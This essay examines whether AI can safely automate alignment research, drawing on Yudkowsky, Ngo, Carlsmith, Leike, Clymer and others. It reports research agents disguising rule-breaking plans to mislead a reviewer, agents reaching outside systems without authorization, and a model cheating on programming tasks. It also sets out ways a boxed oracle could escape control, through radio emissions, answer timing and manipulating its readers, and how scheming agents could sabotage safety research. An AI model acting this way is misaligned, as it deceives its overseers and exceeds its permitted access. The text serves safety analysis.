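An AI that does the research itself needs no brain scans and can run on the computers AI companies already use. Its developers can start with small tasks and check the results before giving it larger ones, whereas a brain scanner is useless for this purpose until it can copy a whole working mind. But the AI has to understand subjects that a behaviorist genie could avoid: how training changes a model, how a model might hide its goals, and what a more capable successor could do that no existing system can.

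It must also do well on many fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which competent experts may disagree. It has to decide which experiments are worth running, judge how far a result from a weak model applies to a stronger one, and recognize when the evidence for a successor's safety is too thin. It must then say so, even if that means its own work has failed. The copied researchers would bring their judgement with them, good or bad, but developers have to train judgement into the AI and then find out whether they can trust it. Redwood Research suggests the judgement of top human experts as a reasonable target, and adds that the AI must try about as hard as people would. An AI that was capable of the work but tried less hard when nobody could check the result would not meet that standard.

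## Can a system do alignment research and still be too weak to be dangerous?

An AI that is too weak to do serious harm doesn't need good goals to be safe. Yudkowsky calls such a system passively safe, and contrasts it with a nuclear core, which melts down unless people design and maintain it to prevent that. If a passively safe AI could do enough alignment research, people could use it to prepare for stronger systems without trusting it first. Much of the appeal of Ngo's 2021 proposal, and later of OpenAI's plan, comes from the hope that something close to this is possible.

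Yudkowsky thinks that a system weak enough to be passively safe won't save anyone. He points out that a sponge is passively safe too, but building one doesn't stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

### The claim that no weak pivotal act exists

A weak pivotal act would be an action that a passively safe AI could take to prevent every other developer from building a catastrophic system. Yudkowsky says nobody has found one because none exists. Stopping the other developers takes a lot of power, since they don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. People can't do it alone, so they need an AI that finds plans they were nowhere near finding, and he thinks any AI able to do that is strong enough to be dangerous.

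He also argues that, although a system can learn some skills from millions of attempts, it couldn't fail a thousand times at disabling the world's chips, because people would notice. The AI would have to succeed at a task far from anything it had practised. He argues that abilities that carry over so well to new problems will also carry over to problems its builders never wanted it to solve.

Yudkowsky has said he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he doesn't think weakness can make such an AGI safe.

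His argument doesn't separate two reasons people can fail at a task. The task may need an idea they would never have, or there may be too few of them to finish in time. They need an AI that outthinks them only in the first case. Alignment research may be largely the second kind of task, since people already do it, and Leike wanted to automate it partly because the field had too few researchers. An experiment also has no opponent trying to make it fail, unless the AI under study is scheming.

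Even a task that needs more than human skill may not need a dangerous system. In a September 2021 draft that he discussed with Yudkowsky, Ngo pointed out that programs much less general than people had expected had succeeded at chess, Go and protein folding. So part of Yudkowsky's argument doesn't apply to alignment research. His demand that something must stop the other developers still applies, because a good alignment method doesn't protect anyone from a developer who ignores it.

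### The argument for a window

A commenter on the published 2021 dialogue started from Yudkowsky's own view that people can productively work on alignment research but can't productively attempt a pivotal act. The commenter argued that if human ability is enough for the research but not for the act, the same must be true of some range of AI ability, and an AI in that range could help align its successors. The commenter accepted that AI might pass through this range very quickly, and didn't claim to know whether the plan would work.

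The argument involves three levels of ability: the level needed for the research (*R*), the level needed for a pivotal act (*P*), and the level at which a misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe (*D*). The human example supports *R* < *P*. But an AI that can do the research is too weak to be dangerous only if *R* < *D*, and *D* may be lower than *P*, since wrecking a civilization could be easier than protecting it from every future AI. The commenter similarly warned against assuming that any AI able to pose a risk could also perform a beneficial pivotal act.

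Human researchers are some evidence for *R* < *D*, because no alignment researcher can kill everyone. But they work at human speed, and they haven't solved the problem. The plan needs what the commenter called "superhuman alignment research", and human researchers are evidence only about research at the human level. *R* depends on how much research is enough, which nobody knows.

An AI's abilities can also be uneven. It might match a good researcher at designing experiments but be much better, or much worse, at breaking into computers. Developers can try to influence this balance, and the commenter listed several safety methods that reduce risk by giving up some ability. With quantilization, for example, a system picks at random from a set of good options, such as the best 5% of those a person might have chosen, instead of taking the action it rates highest, so it rarely does anything extreme.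 Another commenter suggested comparing such methods by how much extra risk of extinction each one brings for a given gain in ability, roughly as an investor compares funds.

### How long AI might stay in the window

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed how good at science an AI could become before it was generally intelligent. Ngo expected AI to become better at scientific research than the least able people before AGI arrived. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if narrow AI overtook them but stalled before it reached Einstein, because their brains are very similar to his. Yudkowsky suspected that it would stall before it overtook anyone. He said that even an AI that could argue competently with an economics professor might only be repeating arguments it had read, which would not make it able to do science.

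He also doubted that a generally intelligent AI would remain a poor scientist for long. Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best players, which persuaded him that the range between weak and brilliant human performance was a little wider than he had thought. But AI seemed to him to be crossing such ranges faster over time. Nate Soares, who was moderating, thought the disagreement might come down to how useful "shallow" AI would get before dangerous things happened.

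A couple of years with expert-level AI could be very valuable, but only if developers used that time for alignment research. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, the leading companies' stated goal is AI general enough to do anything a human can do, from theoretical physics to handling social situations. A company with that goal has little commercial reason to pause at expert level to do alignment research. How long this period lasts will therefore depend on developers' decisions as well as on the technology.

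### Carlsmith's case for the alignment MVP

Carlsmith compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. On the humans-only path, people work out how to build it without handing the research to AI. On the alignment MVP path, they build an alignment MVP first. His argument has five steps:

1. An aligned superintelligence would itself count as an alignment MVP, so building an MVP is no harder.
2. If people could work out how to build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could also work out how to build an alignment MVP.
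3. They could then still build the superintelligence, now with the MVP's help.
4. So whenever the humans-only path is open, the alignment MVP path is open too.
5. The reverse may not hold, because people might be able to build an MVP but need its help to get any further.

These steps seem sound, but they don't show that a weak system can do the research. Step 1 counts a superintelligence as an MVP, so the conclusion in step 4 would hold even if only a superintelligence could do the research. In that case, the two paths would be the same. To recommend the MVP path, Carlsmith also needs the claim that an alignment MVP is much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence. He believes this, and notes that people can dispute it.

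The argument also gives no way to rank the MVP against MIRI's alternative, an AI built for one bounded act. A superintelligence can do everything an MVP can, but an MVP may be unable to design molecular machines, and an AI that can design them may have no knowledge of alignment.

In a separate argument, Carlsmith expects that any AI able to cause a loss of control would also be able to do alignment research at the level of top experts, because a rogue AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually. This would mean that *R* is no higher than *D*, so somebody will probably have AI capable of the research for at least some period before a loss of control.

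This gives some support for a window, but it is an expectation about AI that nobody has built. A system might do enormous damage by hacking computers and manipulating people while still a mediocre researcher, and leave the problem of its own successors until later. Carlsmith also doesn't claim that the capable systems would be safe to use. He worries most about cases where developers have an AI that could do the research but fail to get it to do so safely.

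Carlsmith thinks weaker systems could be useful even if neither path works. Their research could produce evidence that alignment is too hard, which might persuade people to hold back from building superintelligence. An AI would not need to match the best experts to find such evidence.

### The objection in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares rejected the plan to have AI do alignment research in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED). Its eleventh chapter, *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, discusses whether people can direct AI to solve the alignment problem for them. According to *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critical review, the book attributes two versions of the plan to AI companies: "weak superalignment", in which AI only helps people understand whether an AI is aligned, and "strong superalignment", in which AI does all the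 alignment work.

The authors agree that a relatively unintelligent AI could help with interpretability research, which tries to work out what is going on inside a model. But they don't think a weak AI can do enough alignment research, and they deny that help with interpretability amounts to a plan. People can learn what happens inside atoms, they say, and still not know how to build a reactor that won't melt down.

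They think a merely human-level AI would fail at strong superalignment, and would tell its developers so if it was honest. Success would take an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses, and people can't trust such an AI before they have solved alignment. The online supplement *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* explains why they think the work requires so much intelligence. People who work on the problem directly usually find they need to understand much more about intelligence and how to build it, and scientists have made only a little progress on that in seventy years. The supplement argues that an AI that could gain this understanding would also be smart enough to be strategic and deceptive, and that people couldn't tell its correct solutions from its traps.

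Yudkowsky and Soares think *R* is higher than *D*, mainly because they believe alignment requires a new science of intelligence. The reviewer disagrees, and is about 75% confident that people already have the ideas they need to reach moderately superhuman AI safely. In the reviewer's opinion, they still lack evidence about which ideas work. The reviewer would get it from AI that is far better than people at combining evidence and predicting results, but at most human-level in other respects and with little drive to do anything except predict.

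The reviewer compares the problem to raising an army that won't stage a coup. Everybody knows why soldiers sometimes disobey, and the hard part is checking whether their training will hold in new circumstances. A commenter replied that this assumes what it needs to show. A good soldier has to follow the spirit of an order and recognize an illegal one, and anyone who could reliably produce an intelligent being that does both would already have solved alignment.

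Another critic of the book argued that people won't have to align superintelligence with today's knowledge. If earlier AI systems were well aligned, wise and good at reasoning, they would develop much better techniques. They would only have to be capable enough to replace human researchers, and the critic thinks such systems are far easier to align than wildly superhuman ones. A sceptic objected that this assumes the alignment problem has already been solved. The critic replied that developers might align one particular system with methods that would fail on anything stronger, and that this might be enough to start with.

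The critic is right about that distinction, but the reply no longer depends on the AI being weak. The critic guessed that, without special precautions, the chance of scheming would be about 20% for an AI that codes better than any person and about 40% for one that could take over all safety work. For these estimates, the critic assumed that humanity loses immediately if the more capable AI is scheming. An AI like that isn't passively safe, and the plan works only if developers have aligned it.

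### Many fast copies

The same critic also guessed that a lasting solution would take at least 100,000 AI agents, each working for the equivalent of twenty years. That is two million researcher-years, and a workforce of this size can do things that one human-level researcher can't.

joshc, in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but finds the book's core argument much weaker than its authors claim. In a discussion of the book, joshc proposed that developers need only AI agents they can trust with machine learning research tasks that take a year. Thousands of them might have to work together, and as a group they would be smarter than the smartest geniuses. But if developers ran a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher, joshc asked, would the copies suddenly want to take over?

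Presumably they wouldn't, but the reason is that they are trustworthy rather than weak. One participant objected that Anthropic's Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks. Another pointed out that a year of valuable research takes constant general problem-solving, so the agent would probably be a general reasoner, with all the risks that brings. joshc conceded that early human-level systems might scheme, and said the question was too messy for anybody to be confident either way.

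Yudkowsky counts an AI as dangerous if it can do any one of several things: design a nanosystem and pay somebody to assemble it, understand people well enough to manipulate them like machinery, break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, or improve itself until it can do one of the others. Most of these are far beyond a single human-level researcher. But building a smarter AI is close to the job that the research plan describes, and thousands of fast copies might manage it if they could get the computing power. As long as the operators control the chips, the need for computing power limits what the copies can do.

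Speed also matters. Yudkowsky grants that human scientists could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. AI researchers of human quality working 30 times faster than people could do a hundred years of thinking in a little over three years. They still wouldn't have unlimited retries, because a failed attempt with a dangerous enough system would be the last. A century of thinking could also produce other things, perhaps including the technology for a pivotal act, so these fast AI researchers may reach *P* even though people don't.

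They would gain most in work they can do entirely on computers and least where experiments have to run in the physical world, as in much of nanotechnology. That favours alignment research over molecular engineering, but it also favours work on more powerful AI.

The copies might cause a disaster without bad intentions. As another participant in the debate over the book noted, a civilization of human-level AIs is different from a single such AI, and might build a much more powerful misaligned AI by mistake, as humans seem likely to do. A developer who wants to run 100,000 researchers therefore needs good evidence about their goals and judgement, or a reliable way to contain them. That may well be easier than aligning a superintelligence, but it's more than passive safety requires.

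### Theorems and nanomachines

In his 2021 comments on Ngo's draft, Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine" with something proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends. He was less comfortable with the idea of an AI designing nanomachinery. He called the two tasks "legitimately different orders of problem" while discussing with Ngo which kinds of work narrow AI could do. He thought it was no coincidence that, of the two, only nanomachinery offers a path to a pivotal act. But Ngo reported that Yudkowsky considered the gap between very good theorem-proving and influencing the world to be smaller than people expect.

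AI has since become much better at mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. These models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and people graded them.

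Results like these don't settle the argument between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Ngo had predicted that AI would be superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science well before AGI, and Yudkowsky had already made an exception for mathematics. The Olympiad results are good evidence that AI can do difficult mathematics before it can carry out a pivotal act, but poor evidence about research that is much harder to check than a proof.

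Some alignment research is mathematics, as work on the Riemann hypothesis is. If an AI proves a theorem about how an idealized agent behaves, a computer can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI. One commenter on the 2021 dialogue thought even a narrow theorem prover might be worth the risk. Researchers tend to avoid ideas that depend on statements that look hard to prove, and a powerful prover would let them test such ideas with little effort. But somebody would still have to judge whether a trained AI resembles the mathematical model in the theorem.

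Experiments on existing AI models are harder to classify. A proof checker isn't enough to interpret the results, so researchers have to do it. But they can usually repeat an experiment, and a failure rarely hurts anyone. Yudkowsky argues that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at disabling the world's chips, but developers can give an AI thousands of small experiments to practise on. It may therefore become good at them without the far-reaching abilities that worry him.

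Assessing the overall safety of a more powerful successor is more like working on nanomachinery. It requires predicting how a new kind of system will behave in the world, and one mistake could be fatal. Yudkowsky expects many alignment problems to appear for the first time in systems that are already dangerous. If he is right, an AI could do excellent experiments on weak models and never come across the problem that matters most.

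A weak AI could therefore take over part of alignment research, and how much this helps depends on how large that part is. If proofs and repeatable experiments make up half of the work, automating all of them would only double what the same staff can do. Leike wanted to automate at least 99% of the work. Whatever the share, people would still have to decide whether the next system is safe.

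## Is a system safer if it only produces research?

Developers could limit how an AI affects the world instead of keeping it weak. An AI that only produces research has no factories or robots of its own, and people decide what to do with its findings.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

An AI that affects the world only by answering questions is called an oracle. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* has the standard classification. *Superintelligence 15*, a summary written for a reading group, lists his four types:

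- An oracle answers questions and does nothing else. A pocket calculator is a very narrow one.
- A genie carries out orders, like Arbital's task AGI.
- A sovereign acts on its own judgement. A member of the reading group gave self-driving cars as a modest present-day example.
- A tool has no goals of its own. An oracle could be a tool, or it could be an agent with goals that can act only through its answers.

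An oracle seems safer than a genie because people can read an answer before they act on it. Bostrom suggests that anyone planning to confine a genie might do better to ask for blueprints instead of actions. But he also thinks each type could ultimately do more or less what the others can. If people build whatever an oracle designs, the oracle has much the same effect as a genie, only more slowly.

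In *Re: Passive AI*, a mailing-list post, Bostrom (2005) quoted Michael Wilson, who had studied how to build an oracle. Wilson thought an oracle would be much easier to build than the designs Yudkowsky was proposing, but still "tremendously dangerous". He warned that anyone who asked an oracle for a plan of action would be letting it reshape the world through them. Bostrom replied that he had no settled opinion on whether to prefer oracles.

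In a passage reprinted in *Superintelligence 15*, Yudkowsky argued that even a superintelligent oracle would need goals, contrary to what some people had hoped, because it has to decide how to think. It must choose what to find out, pick one answer from a vast number of possible ones and perhaps improve its own code. Answering a question feels effortless to people, he argued, because they don't notice the work their brains do. His argument means that builders can't avoid the problem of goals just by asking for answers, though it doesn't show that an oracle's goals would be harmful. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also concluded that even an AI this restricted presents considerable challenges.

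### The Zermelo-Fraenkel oracle

An Arbital dialogue, now on LessWrong, is about how much builders would have to restrict an oracle before they could trust it. Alice wants to build one, and Bob looks for ways it could escape her control.

Alice first seals the AI in a chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link for its answers. Bob points out that currents in the AI's circuits also affect the radio waves leaving the chamber, and that people can't foresee everything a much smarter mind might do with them. Alice adds three layers of simulation and tells the AI nothing about its hardware. Bob says that it could still manipulate whoever reads its answers, and could learn a lot by studying its own code. Alice limits each answer to a few bits. Bob notes that the AI could send extra information by choosing when to answer, so she fixes the timing too.

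A few bits can still matter a great deal. Alice would use them to learn which of two policies is more likely to get the world out of danger from AI. Bob replies that nobody could trust the answer, because an AI with the wrong goals could pick the policy that leads to another hostile AI.

Alice then gives up on advice and asks only for proofs. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI looks for a proof in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms for modern mathematics. A program checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. Nobody reads the proof, and thermite destroys the verifier afterwards. Bob agrees that this might work.

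The design is safe because people don't have to trust the AI. It can withhold a proof, but it can't make a correct verifier accept an invalid one. An output of 1 therefore means that the theorem has a proof, whatever the AI's goals, while an output of 0 means only that the AI didn't supply one. With *n* theorems, the AI can choose among at most 2ⁿ patterns of answers, so it can send a reader at most *n* bits. A page of 2,000 letters and spaces would let it send up to about 9,500 bits. People still have to trust the verifier, the isolation of the machine and the consistency of the axioms.

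Bob says that, unfortunately, the oracle is now useless for saving the world. Alice argues that it could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob accepts that some fields would advance by decades, but he thinks MIRI's work would advance by only a week or a month. He says its researchers spend most of their time thinking up theorems, and when they know exactly what they want to prove, they almost always know already whether it is true.

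Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems too. That would be more useful, but it would also let the AI influence how people design future AI. Bob worries that the AI would propose a framework with a hidden flaw that lets it take over.

Bob's estimate applies to the kind of mathematics MIRI was doing, and a research programme with many precise conjectures would gain more. According to LessWrong's entry on pivotal acts, if someone found a spectacularly clever use for the oracle, MIRI would make it a research priority, but no one has found one yet. Arbital's *Boxed AI* describes the general difficulty as finding a channel that carries information important enough to be pivotal but that an AI can't use to manipulate its operators.

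### What makes a channel narrow

A channel is narrow, in the relevant sense, if the AI has little power to steer events through it, and the number of bits is a poor measure of that power. Alice's question about the two policies and her theorem verifier both produce a single bit. The verifier's bit is safe because a machine has checked it and people would do little with it, whereas the policy advice is dangerous because people would act on it without being able to check it.

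In that sense, narrowing the channel always makes an AI less useful, because it limits the AI's ability to steer events toward good outcomes as well as bad ones. At the extreme, a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is perfectly safe but can't steer events at all. Bob therefore asks how much safety each restriction adds. He says that if an oracle were only 0.01% safer than a genie, the gain wouldn't justify giving up the genie's greater ability to protect people from other AIs.

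In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that no output is both simple enough for people to check and powerful enough to save the world. This is a strong objection to relying on a single answer from an oracle, but a weaker one to a research programme, which can combine thousands of modest results that people have checked one at a time. The conclusion drawn from those results may still be much harder to check than the individual results.

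### How much trust each kind of research needs

Alignment research produces several kinds of output, which differ in how much people have to take on trust. The table covers four of them.

| Output | What people take on trust | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The proof checker, and the match between the theorem and real AI systems | The theorem still holds but doesn't apply, so people may rely on a guarantee they don't have |
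| Experimental result | That the experiment measured what it claims to, and that the result holds elsewhere | Usually wasted work, which a repeat of the experiment can reveal |
| Training method | That it improved the model's real behaviour as well as its test scores, without side effects | The next model has a fault that its developers may not notice |
| Recommendation to deploy | That somebody weighed all the evidence correctly, including what it leaves out | Developers give power to a misaligned system, perhaps irreversibly |

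The proofs in this table are riskier than those of the Zermelo-Fraenkel oracle, because researchers would read them and might let the AI choose what to prove.

Experimental results can be accurate and still mislead. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. One of the agents' best methods worked well on small models, but when the researchers adapted it to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production systems, they measured a gain of 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspected they had adapted it badly, but also noted that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to develop them. The failure did no harm because the researchers tested the method before relying on it.

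### Why a training method is a strong channel

A training method changes how the next system behaves and may change its goals. People can read all of the code and training examples and still be unable to predict those goals.

A small amount of training data can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner mostly used Claude agents to improve small open models, but they also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct ten kinds of alignment failure in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet could supply training data but could not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best used about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72%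 for the released Opus 4.8, which had undergone Anthropic's full alignment training.

This is encouraging for automated alignment research, but it also shows how much influence an AI can have through a dataset that would fit in a few books. If 2,400 well-chosen examples can make a model behave much better, badly chosen ones might make it behave much worse, though Chen and colleagues didn't test that. They also didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they warn that an audit is only a stand-in for behaviour in real use.

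Side effects can also get past the checks. In their work on small open models, the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. For all ten alignment failures, the methods they reported still lowered scores on a test of following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The check used only 200 test prompts, so it could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but a drop in all ten cases probably isn't. A change in a model's goals could be harder to detect than a change in how well it follows instructions, especially if the model was hiding it.

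Developers can still test a newly trained model before they give it any power, so a bad training method doesn't have to cause a disaster. They lose that protection when they follow a recommendation to deploy. The recommendation may be a single word, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that it can be wrong even if every study behind it is right, because the studies may all depend on the same mistaken assumption. A mistaken recommendation to wait is safer in itself, though it could let a less careful rival get ahead.

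### Research agents are not oracles

The automated researchers of 2026 do much more than answer questions. Chen and colleagues' agents search the web, write programs, train models and submit the results for scoring. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another agent that corrects safety failures by retraining models with minimal human intervention. In Bostrom's terms, these systems are closer to genies, because they carry out an assignment through many actions, most of which nobody reviews beforehand.

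Developers allow this because running an experiment is an action. A pure oracle could only suggest experiments and wait for people to run them, and people would quickly become the bottleneck. Chen and colleagues collected 1,601 methods from their agents, far too many for people to check by rerunning each one.

They did put safeguards between the agents and the results. Before training, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper, and another AI compared the paper with the code and could reject it. A separate program scored the trained model, partly on tests the agents couldn't see. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a plan that broke the rules. None of these attempts produced one of the three best methods for its problem, but they resemble what Bob feared, which was that an AI would use its permitted output to manipulate whoever checks it. The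 agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the safeguards might do worse against an AI that was.

Some restrictions may barely affect agents' performance. When the researchers cut off internet access in one run, they detected no loss, although the agents could still consult a survey of earlier work. One run is weak evidence, but developers should find out which kinds of access their agents need. In 2026, research and test agents reached external computer systems without authorization, so developers can't assume that an agent will stick to its assignment.

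### Compared with a system built to act

Research has an important safety advantage over physical action because a mistake in a paper has no effect until somebody uses the paper. If an AI releases self-replicating machines into the open air, a mistake takes effect at once and may be impossible to undo.

A system built for a pivotal act could offer some of the same protection. It might only design the machines and leave people to build them, or describe its plan and wait for approval. But *Superintelligence 15* points out that a preview of the plan may not help if the AI misunderstands what people value, because it won't know which details to point out to them. A research report has the same problem if it leaves out a flaw its author didn't recognize.

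The safety advantage is therefore large for proofs and repeatable experiments, but much smaller for training methods that developers apply to a more powerful successor. A design for a machine that doesn't think may be safer than a training method, because the latter produces another mind whose goals people have to check. Almost none of the advantage remains when the AI recommends deploying a new system, because its judgement then decides whether that system gets power over the world. To keep the advantage, developers have to restrict what their research agents can reach, and people have to be able to judge the research before they use it.

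## Can people tell good alignment research from bad?

The plan to automate alignment research depends on research being easier for people to check than to produce. If it is, AI could write thousands of proposals and a small human staff could sort the good ones from the bad.

Leike made his fullest case for this in December 2022, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. Most computer scientists believe that, for a large class of mathematical problems, checking a solution takes far less work than finding one. Leike sees the same pattern elsewhere. Football fans can tell which team is winning without being able to play at that level, and shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one.

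Leike's closest comparison is with peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review (four reviewers at three hours each). Yet reviewing committees agreed with each other 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of all papers at random would already agree about 63% of the time, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. Leike claimed only that they can recognize a paper good enough for NeurIPS.

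He also listed exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of food supplements can't test the pills without laboratory equipment, and poor products often flood the market. Checking gets much harder when somebody is trying to fool the reviewer. A programmer who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden fault in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this will approve the code. Reviewers who don't dare to run a suspicious program may find it easier to rewrite it than to find the flaw.

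Leike had argued that people would have the same trouble judging proposals from humans. A critic answered that people rely on more than the text when they judge a colleague's proposal. They assume that any mistakes are honest and that the colleague didn't choose the proposal because it would get past them.

### Missed ideas and accepted mistakes

In an online discussion of his "minimum viable product" proposal, Leike argued that it is much more important for reviewers to reject every bad proposal than to recognize every good one. If they overlook most of the good proposals, the developer can use more computing power to generate more of them, but more computing power doesn't help if they accept a bad one. Leike doubted that people could reject every bad proposal on their own, and put his hopes in reviewers assisted by AI.

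When good proposals are rare, reviewers can reject nearly all the bad ones and still accept more bad proposals than good. Suppose an AI writes 10,000 proposals, of which 100 would work, and reviewers accept half of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. They end up with 50 good proposals and 99 bad ones. Another 10,000 proposals would give them more good ones, but about two-thirds of what they accepted would still be bad. For 99% of the accepted proposals to be good, reviewers could accept only about one bad proposal in 20,000.

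Some critics think persuasive mistakes outnumber correct answers by far more than this. One imagined 2²⁰⁰ possible texts that would look promising to a reviewer, of which only 2¹⁰⁰ would be correct. An AI that picked a promising text at random would be right once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, and choosing texts that look even more promising wouldn't help. A defender of the plan replied that the same count applies to human authors, who still produce good work. He thought fooling reviewers was easier than doing good work when the review was short, but soon became harder when well-informed critics had time to look for flaws.

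This is a good reply to the arithmetic, because researchers don't pick texts at random. But it means people have to know something about how the AI arrives at its proposals, and can't rely only on reading them.

In cryptography, people have often trusted ciphers because of informal arguments that turned out to have gaps. One participant guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth as much effort as people had already spent learning what makes a cipher good. Nobody has yet proved AES secure. If alignment is similar, most of the work is learning what to check for.

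### Garbage in, garbage out

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that training an AI on reviewers' approval makes checking harder. He was applying Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once somebody optimizes for it. An AI rewarded whenever reviewers like its proposal will learn to produce whatever wins their approval, including proposals they approve by mistake. Wentworth thinks checking is easy in mathematics and physics because those fields define precisely what they study, which alignment doesn't do yet.

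Yudkowsky illustrated the objection with a thought experiment in a comment to Joshua Clymer (joshc on LessWrong). Suppose that in 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, wanted an AI to tell it honestly whether its forecast of AGI around 2050 was groundless. The funder could train the AI only on its own material, and whenever it held an essay contest about its mistakes, its judges gave the prize to someone who reassured them. Yudkowsky asked how an AI trained on those judgements would learn to say that the judges were wrong. Other commenters complained that the funder's forecast had covered a wide range of dates, but his question doesn't depend on who was right about AGI. He said MIRI would have the same problem with its own judges.

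In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), Clymer proposed grading how an AI forms its beliefs instead of the beliefs themselves. Graders would check whether it changes its mind when the evidence changes and whether it notices important uncertainties. They would use questions they have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether guns should be legal. The developer would train several agents in slightly different ways and let them research and debate a question together before asking them anything important, such as whether to deploy a new model.

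To test this method, developers could withhold everything published after 2020 from the agents and see whether they forecast later events and rediscover later results. Clymer accepts that the agents may keep some human biases, as long as they reach better conclusions than people would on their own. He concedes that the method fails if an agent is already badly misaligned, for instance if it pursues only a high score, and that developers need other research to rule out such misalignment.

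One commenter thought Clymer had taken "slop" to mean bad work, when critics mean work that is subtly wrong and hard to tell from good work. The commenter found that correcting a language model's mathematics often took longer than doing it from scratch. Reasoning can also look open-minded without being so, and it takes time and expertise to tell the difference. Clymer replied that agents trained to look for subtle mistakes would find them, insofar as people can identify such mistakes. Yudkowsky, however, doubted people's ability to identify them.

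Another worry was that an AI might recognize which parts of its work people can check, and do those parts better than the rest. Preventing this would mean withholding so much knowledge from the AI that it might be useless for many kinds of research. Clymer suggested that agents could watch each other and correct any drift. His critic answered that most groups of people assigned to solve alignment will at some point decide to do something else, and that groups of AIs could drift in stranger ways.

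Clymer's proposal improves on training for agreement, because people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree that somebody reasoned badly. The test with withheld results also gives developers a known answer to compare with. But the test only covers questions that people have already settled, which won't include whether a new and more capable AI is scheming.

### Automating the checkable work first

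A developer could start with work that doesn't require this much trust. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it:

- In "number-go-up" work, people ask whether a measurement improved, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. Anthropic's agents have had their successes on measurable failures like this.
- Normal science relies on experiments and mathematics. Reviewers ask if an experiment was well designed and if the explanation predicts anything new. One example is the discovery that training a model to write insecure code can make it misaligned in unrelated ways.
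- Conceptual research is work that neither experiments nor proofs can settle by the time people need to use it, so they can only think and argue. It includes describing possible threats, choosing a strategy and putting together the case that a system is safe.

Whether research is conceptual in this sense depends on how people check it, not on how much insight it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, because others could test its predictions.

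Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment research. Researchers can see inside an AI model and repeat an experiment at computer speed, while neuroscientists have far less access to the brain. He is more worried about conceptual research, because people have a poor record of agreeing about philosophy or forecasts of the distant future.

His plan is to automate the experimental work first, then do a huge amount of it to find better ways of checking conceptual work. Some of these methods would help people judge the research, and others the AI that produced it. A detective does both when he believes an alibi because it is detailed and he doubts the suspect could have invented so much detail. This reasoning would fail if the suspect were a superintelligence, because it could invent the detail.

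Carlsmith suggests several experiments that automated researchers could run at scale:

- They could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see if physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them.
- They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI help allow people to find them.
- They could train an AI on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that people can still grade. The results would be evidence about how it handles problems that nobody can grade.
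- They could study a model's internal workings for signs of what it is trying to do.

People might be able to build an AI that does conceptual research without first doing much of it themselves, just as they could build one that does physics without making discoveries in physics, so the plan isn't circular. Carlsmith expects people to need conceptual advances on the way to a safe superintelligence, but he is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP won't require major ones. He admits that the safety case for an MVP would still be partly conceptual, because people would have to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk, and they would have to do this before they had an AI they trusted to help.

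### How honest research could mislead

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think this step could go badly wrong. In their model, people and many copies of Agent N work out how to align its successor, Agent N+1, and write the overall safety assessment that decides whether Agent N+1 joins the work on Agent N+2. The plan requires that Agent 0 isn't scheming, and that each new agent is only a little more capable than the last so that the research stays feasible.

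Bowkis and colleagues warn that everybody could do honest work and produce convincing results, and the developer could still deploy a misaligned AI, believing it to be aligned. A scheming agent could also sabotage the research, but their argument doesn't depend on this. They set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next agent, because the developer would then at least know it had failed.

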